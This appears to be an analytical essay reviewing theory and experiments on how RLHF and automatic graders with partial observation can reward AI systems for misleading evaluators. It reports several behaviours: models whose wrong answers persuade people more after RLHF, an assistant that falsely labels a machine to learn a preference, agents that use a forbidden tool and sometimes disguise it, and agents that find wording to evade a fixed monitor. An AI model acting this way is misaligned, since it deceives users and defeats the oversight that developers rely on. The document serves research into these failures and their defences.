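Ambiguity can still arise here, and the earlier formula becomes a special case. The ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every trajectory can be written as a weighted combination of the feature beliefs that the available observations produce. In the living room, suppose the owner sometimes sees a clear floor and thinks there is a 90% chance the debris went in the bin. At other times they see a clear floor with the couch slightly out of place and think the chance is only 50%. They value the first scene at 1.15 and the second at 0.19. From these values, the learner can work out that the bin is worth 1.39 and the couch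 −1, although the owner never finds out where any debris went. A learner can therefore benefit when the evaluator's suspicion varies, as long as the learner knows how it varies.

That condition is still hard to meet, because the learner needs to know the features and the beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity itself. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which might contain the features people use. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

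### An assistant that wants what the person wants

All of this assumes that the system is trying to score well on someone's feedback. Emmons and colleagues drop that assumption and use an *assistance game*, in which a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the person knows at the start what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to find out. In their version, the person and the assistant may each see things that the other can't. Emmons conceived the project and ran its experiments, and Caspar Oesterheld proved the main results.

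An assistant that shares the person's goals often has reason to be open. Suppose it can try to install CUDA with logging off or switch logging on first, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then do nothing or run an experiment, which gives a reward of +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment gives −0.5 on average, so they do nothing and get 0. With a log, they run it only when it will work and get 0.5 on average. The assistant shares that reward, so it switches logging on, which lets the person see its failures.

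Emmons and colleagues then ask whether the assistant would ever interfere with what the person observes. An action *interferes with observations* if some other action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by scrambling the first, without knowing the true state.

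An assistant that shares the person's goals may still have reason to interfere with what the person observes. A classic result in decision theory holds that free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. That result doesn't rule out interference in an assistance game, because the assistant makes decisions too.

In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, out of ten in total. The person sees which versions are available but not which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant sees which are compatible and can only remove versions from the list. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, and all but one interfere. Installing a version that is both available and compatible is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

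The best assistant removes every incompatible version, so the person can pick anything still listed and always get 1. In the paper's formal model, all combinations with at least one compatible version are equally likely, and a person choosing from the full list would get a compatible version only about 53% of the time. The person doesn't have to know what the assistant is doing or interpret the list as a coded message.

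The classic result still holds in a different form. Removing a version at random would destroy information, but removing exactly the incompatible ones adds some, because the shortened list reflects what the assistant knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that if one judges the assistant's whole policy by how much information it gives a person who knows it, then in at least one best pair of policies, the assistant never interferes. The reasoning extends the original argument, since a person who received the more informative signal could always scramble it themselves and act as before.

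The assistant has no need to interfere, even at the level of single actions, if it knows nothing the person doesn't. The same is true if it can send the person unlimited messages that take no time or effort, because it could then leave the list alone and say which versions work. Real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to interfere to persist in practice.

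### Asking by misdirection, and sparing people detail

Sometimes the missing information is the person's own preference. In another example, someone picks one of two computers in a cluster, and the assistant will later pick one for them. The later choice is worth 10 if the assistant correctly guesses whether they prefer machines with graphics processors, and 0 otherwise. Both current machines have ordinary processors of different makes, and getting the preferred make is worth only 1. If the machines were labeled honestly, the person's choice would not show whether they prefer graphics processors, so the assistant falsely labels one machine as having them and watches which one the person chooses.

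If the assistant would otherwise have to guess at even odds, honesty yields 1 + 5 = 6 on average. The false listing yields 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, because the person gets their preferred make only half the time. Most people would call the false listing a lie. Emmons and colleagues prefer "interference" to "deception" because someone who knew the assistant's policy could allow for it and still have accurate probabilities. A person who believed the listing, however, would be wrong.

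Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't remove this incentive, because the person is the one with something to communicate. The incentive disappears if both can send messages freely. In principle, it also disappears if the person plays perfectly, because they could use the choice itself as a code, for instance by choosing the first machine to signal "graphics processors". Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. They accept that an assistant could just ask if it had one decision to make, but think that asking every time would become a burden if it had many.

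The remaining incentive comes from people's mistakes and can arise when neither side has private information. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so they err more often when less is at stake.

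With the manual, they choose wrongly 27% of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7. Their average reward is 3.86. With the summary, they always think the better setting is worth 4, choose wrongly less than 2% of the time and get 3.93. The classic result doesn't apply because it assumes someone who always takes the best option given what they know, while this person makes more mistakes when they learn that the stakes are low and can't ignore that information.

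In one of the paper's experiments, the assistant should hide more from less reliable people. A person chooses among five products, and each product's value is the sum of two qualities, one that the person sees and one that the assistant may see. When the person chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five products. When the person is more reliable, hiding too many products destroys useful information. In the manual example, the pattern is reversed, and the assistant prefers the full manual when β is low and the summary when β is high. The examples differ because the person can't choose a hidden product, so the assistant is taking over the decision, whereas the summary leaves both settings available.

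Withholding information therefore doesn't prove that an assistant's goals differ from the user's. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let people override the interference. For the CUDA list, this might be a note that the assistant has hidden some incompatible versions, with a button to show them. But an assistant that can write such a note can also say which versions work, so it wouldn't need to hide any.

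## Evidence from trained models, and the dispute over what formal counterexamples add

The agents in the earlier examples are simple enough that their behavior can be worked out by hand. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with real language models and people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they asked people to judge the work of small models before and after RLHF.

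In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run the code and write their own tests.

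RLHF raised the evaluators' approval in both tasks but hardly changed how often the models were right. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept as correct, rose from 41% to 65% on the questions with a reward model built for that task, and from 47% to 70% with a general-purpose one. On the programs it rose from 30% to 48%. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so the increase there wasn't due to less effort.

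### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Lang has pointed out that these results can be stated directly in the theory's terms. If a correct output has a true return of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the evaluator's verdict is the apparent return, then a policy's average E+ is the share of its outputs that are wrong but approved, and its average E− is the share that are right but rejected. If a model gets no better or worse at the task, higher approval has to come from more false positives, fewer false negatives, or both. Lang noted that the study found the increase in false positives but no decrease in false negatives, and he expected that testing more models and tasks would eventually show such a decrease.

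The published figures allow a rough check, because

approval rate − share correct = E+ − E−

error rate = E+ + E−

If correctness stayed exactly the same, the changes in percentage points were:

| Task and training reward | Approval | Error rate | Implied E+ | Implied E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | −1.0 |
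| Programs, automatic tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.4 | 0.0 |

Overestimation rose in every case. Underestimation fell in only one, by a point or two depending on how much accuracy dropped, which is too little to count as evidence of overjustification.

The table can't confirm the theorem, because arithmetic alone guarantees that E+ − E− rises with approval. But nobody could have worked out in advance that approval would diverge from correctness, or by how much.

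### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on the study but came to doubt it. The reward models in the question task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the cut ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model can't learn to answer correctly without that information, so it may learn to sound convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

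They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and what they call reward hacking didn't return. So the missing story explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it can't fully explain why the model got worse.

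Their definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall while the training reward rises. In the theory, the gap between apparent and true return widens even if accuracy stays flat as the reward rises. Their result therefore counts against the claim that RLHF made the model worse at the task, but less clearly against the claim that it made wrong answers more persuasive. They didn't repeat the human study, and only that study measured whether the answers persuaded people.

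Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the story was deliberately left out of the reward model's input, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that Wen's paper never mentions the choice. They seem right that a careful developer wouldn't run RLHF this way. Yet the flaw brings the experiment closer to the formal model studied by Lang and colleagues. A reward model without the story has to give the same score to a true claim and an equally well-argued false one, just as the owner of the living room has to value the bin and the couch alike.

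In the question task, the human evaluators had the whole passage but too little time to use it, a limitation the theorems don't cover. So although partial observation was present in training, nobody has shown that it caused the result.

### Changing what the evaluator sees

An older case fits the theory better, though it is only an anecdote. Lang and Forré recall an early RLHF experiment from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. They lacked a view from another angle, which a second camera would presumably have provided.

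A test of cause has to change only what the evaluator sees, and *RLHS* comes closest to doing this. In its experiments, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The evaluator rates the conversation either as soon as it ends or after learning how the purchase turned out. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the shopper's benefit fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had features they didn't. When the evaluator learned the outcome first, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

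Another language model played the evaluator during training, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True benefit (−1 to 1) | Regretted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This closely matches the situation the theorem describes. The first chatbot looks about as good as the second but is much worse, and the drop of more than a point once people learn the truth directly measures how far they had overestimated it. Since the two chatbots differ in what the evaluator knew, the missing information is well supported as a cause, at least for small models and a simulated evaluator.

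Most comparisons between finished models are much weaker evidence. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured how far a conversation moved a simulated listener's beliefs away from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the large Llama 3.1 model played someone selling a house, it scored 0.20 before instruction tuning (the training, often including RLHF, that turns a raw model into an assistant) and 0.67 after. When it gave nutrition advice, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. Instruction tuning changes many things at once, so even the increase fits the pattern without showing that RLHF caused it.

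The same researchers also trained a smaller model with a penalty for leaving the listener with false beliefs. It scored 0.11 on the house task, against 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is the closest thing to a trial of belief-aware training on a language model, but the problem was easier because the training program had a list of true facts about the house to check beliefs against. The learner in belief-aware RLHF has no such list of what the evaluator really wants.

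### When a program does the grading

Developers increasingly train models against tests and other automatic checks. The theorem also covers such training, since its proof doesn't depend on where the score comes from.

The programming half of the study by Wen and colleagues was already an example. No person gave feedback during training. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, but it counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward rule because their evaluators also tended to write a few simple tests, and its results agreed with people's judgments about as well as people agreed with each other.

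A grader like this one can overestimate a program but never underestimate it, because any program that passes every test also passes the two simplest. E− is therefore zero for every policy. If training misses the optimum and the best policy isn't among those the grader rates highest, the only failure the theorem allows is deceptive inflation. More generally, a check can produce overjustification only if it rejects some correct answers, for example by demanding a particular format that makes the work worse.

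"Deceptive" is an awkward word for this, because a test suite can't hold a false belief. A person forms one later by trusting the result, as people did in this experiment. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the RLHF model's program passed 27% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test. The RLHF model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which encouraged the students to test programs instead of reading them.

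Wen and colleagues also trained models against the full measure of correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which supports the view that the incomplete grader caused the problem. Chandna and colleagues object that the training setup also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code. The models trained against the full measure were probably under the same limits, and if so, the limits can't explain the whole difference.

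Li and colleagues reported a starker case in November 2026. Their agents answer questions by searching, but can also use a forbidden tool that gives them the right answer. The reward depends only on the final answer. Before training, three small models used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases. Afterwards they used it almost every time, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell to zero, from between 16% and 33%. The agents concealed this in only 5% to 15% of cases, by presenting the forbidden answer as an ordinary search result, so "deception" describes a small part of what happened.

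Li and colleagues then added a monitor, another language model that reads the full record of what the agent did and lowers the agent's reward when it finds a violation. When they trained the monitor alongside the agent, use of the tool fell to zero and honest success rose to between 38% and 47%. That is good evidence that hiding the agent's steps from the grader caused the problem. But when they left the same monitor untrained, the agents still used the tool in 25% to 97% of cases, so the grader evidently needs to be able to use the evidence as well as see it.

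Li and colleagues' results are less clear-cut in role-play, where a user asks the agent about a mistake it has made or a hidden motive it has. They write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in every setting, but in their role-play figures it rose from 88% to 93% in one model and fell in the other two, from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31%. Training on what looks good doesn't always increase deception, and the theorem doesn't imply that it does.

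A developer can read an automatic grader's code and know exactly what it checks, but can't inspect a person's beliefs the same way. Being able to read the code doesn't help belief-aware RLHF, which uses beliefs to recover the values behind a judgement, because two unit tests have no values behind them. The developer has to write better tests or give the grader more information.

### Proofs or experiments first

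Emmons told Filan that he wanted something concrete to show researchers from other fields. A proof suits that purpose because a sceptic can check every assumption. The CUDA example's assumptions may be unrealistic, but they are all stated. By contrast, one of the main results from the experiment by Wen and colleagues is in doubt because of a setting for prompt length that appears in the code but not in the paper.

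Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave a different reason in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. In their process, one person proposes a training method, another describes a situation in which it would fail, and the first person tries again. The failure doesn't have to be likely, because they want methods that work even in the worst case anyone can coherently describe. They can look for such cases without first building a dangerous system.

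Lang and colleagues in effect play two rounds of this game, without training a language model. They show that naive RLHF fails on the CUDA example, propose giving the learner the evaluator's beliefs, and show that this fails on the same example too. The weakness of the approach is that one counterexample is enough to reject a method, even if the method works in other cases. Belief-aware RLHF completely fixes the NumPy example, and a developer choosing between imperfect methods would want to know whether real tasks are more like that example or the CUDA one.

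The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009) that a model that doesn't closely resemble anything real can show that something people thought impossible is possible. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which residents who would happily live in a mixed neighbourhood still end up segregated. This gives anyone who thought that segregation must come from strong prejudice a reason to doubt that assumption.

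On this account, a counterexample is only as valuable as the belief it overturns, which counts against the headline result about deception. Few people who had heard about the robot hand would have insisted that RLHF couldn't reward work that only looks good, and it isn't surprising that outcomes that look the same get the same score. The CUDA example is less obvious and more valuable, because it refutes the natural beliefs that a sufficiently suspicious evaluator is safe and that a learner who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could correct for it. No experiment had refuted either belief, and it is hard to see how one could have, since a failed experiment always leaves open that a bit more suspicion or a better model of the evaluator would have worked.

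Wen and colleagues argue for experiments. They accept that RLHF is likely in theory to make models more misleading, but want to know whether this happens in practice, how models do it and which defences work. They also distrust failures that researchers build on purpose. Earlier work had found that a simple detector using a model's internal activity could almost perfectly identify bad code from a model trained to sabotage. On their own RLHF-trained models, a similar detector did little better than guessing. If artificial experiments can be this misleading about defences, examples with a handful of states should be no more reliable.

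Their study also found that the models invented statistics to support wrong answers and made fewer of the careless errors that people look for first. Li and colleagues found that agents under a fixed monitor often behaved better for a while and then discovered wording that got past it. These details matter to anyone designing a defence, and researchers can get them only by watching a model learn, not from a theorem about E+.

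Chandna and colleagues accept the theory but reject the experiment. They say it is clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on their own users' reactions. But they question how strongly the incentive acts in standard RLHF, where paid raters give the feedback. A proof can't establish that strength, and neither can an experiment whose model was unable to do the task.

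Emmons doesn't think theory should replace experiments either. He suggested to Filan that researchers take their favourite examples of AI deception and check whether the theory explains them or something else does. He also proposed an easy test of belief-aware training, in which researchers ask a language model what a person would believe after seeing the agent's output and add the answer to the reward model's training data. Nobody appears to have published that test yet, or any test of overjustification.
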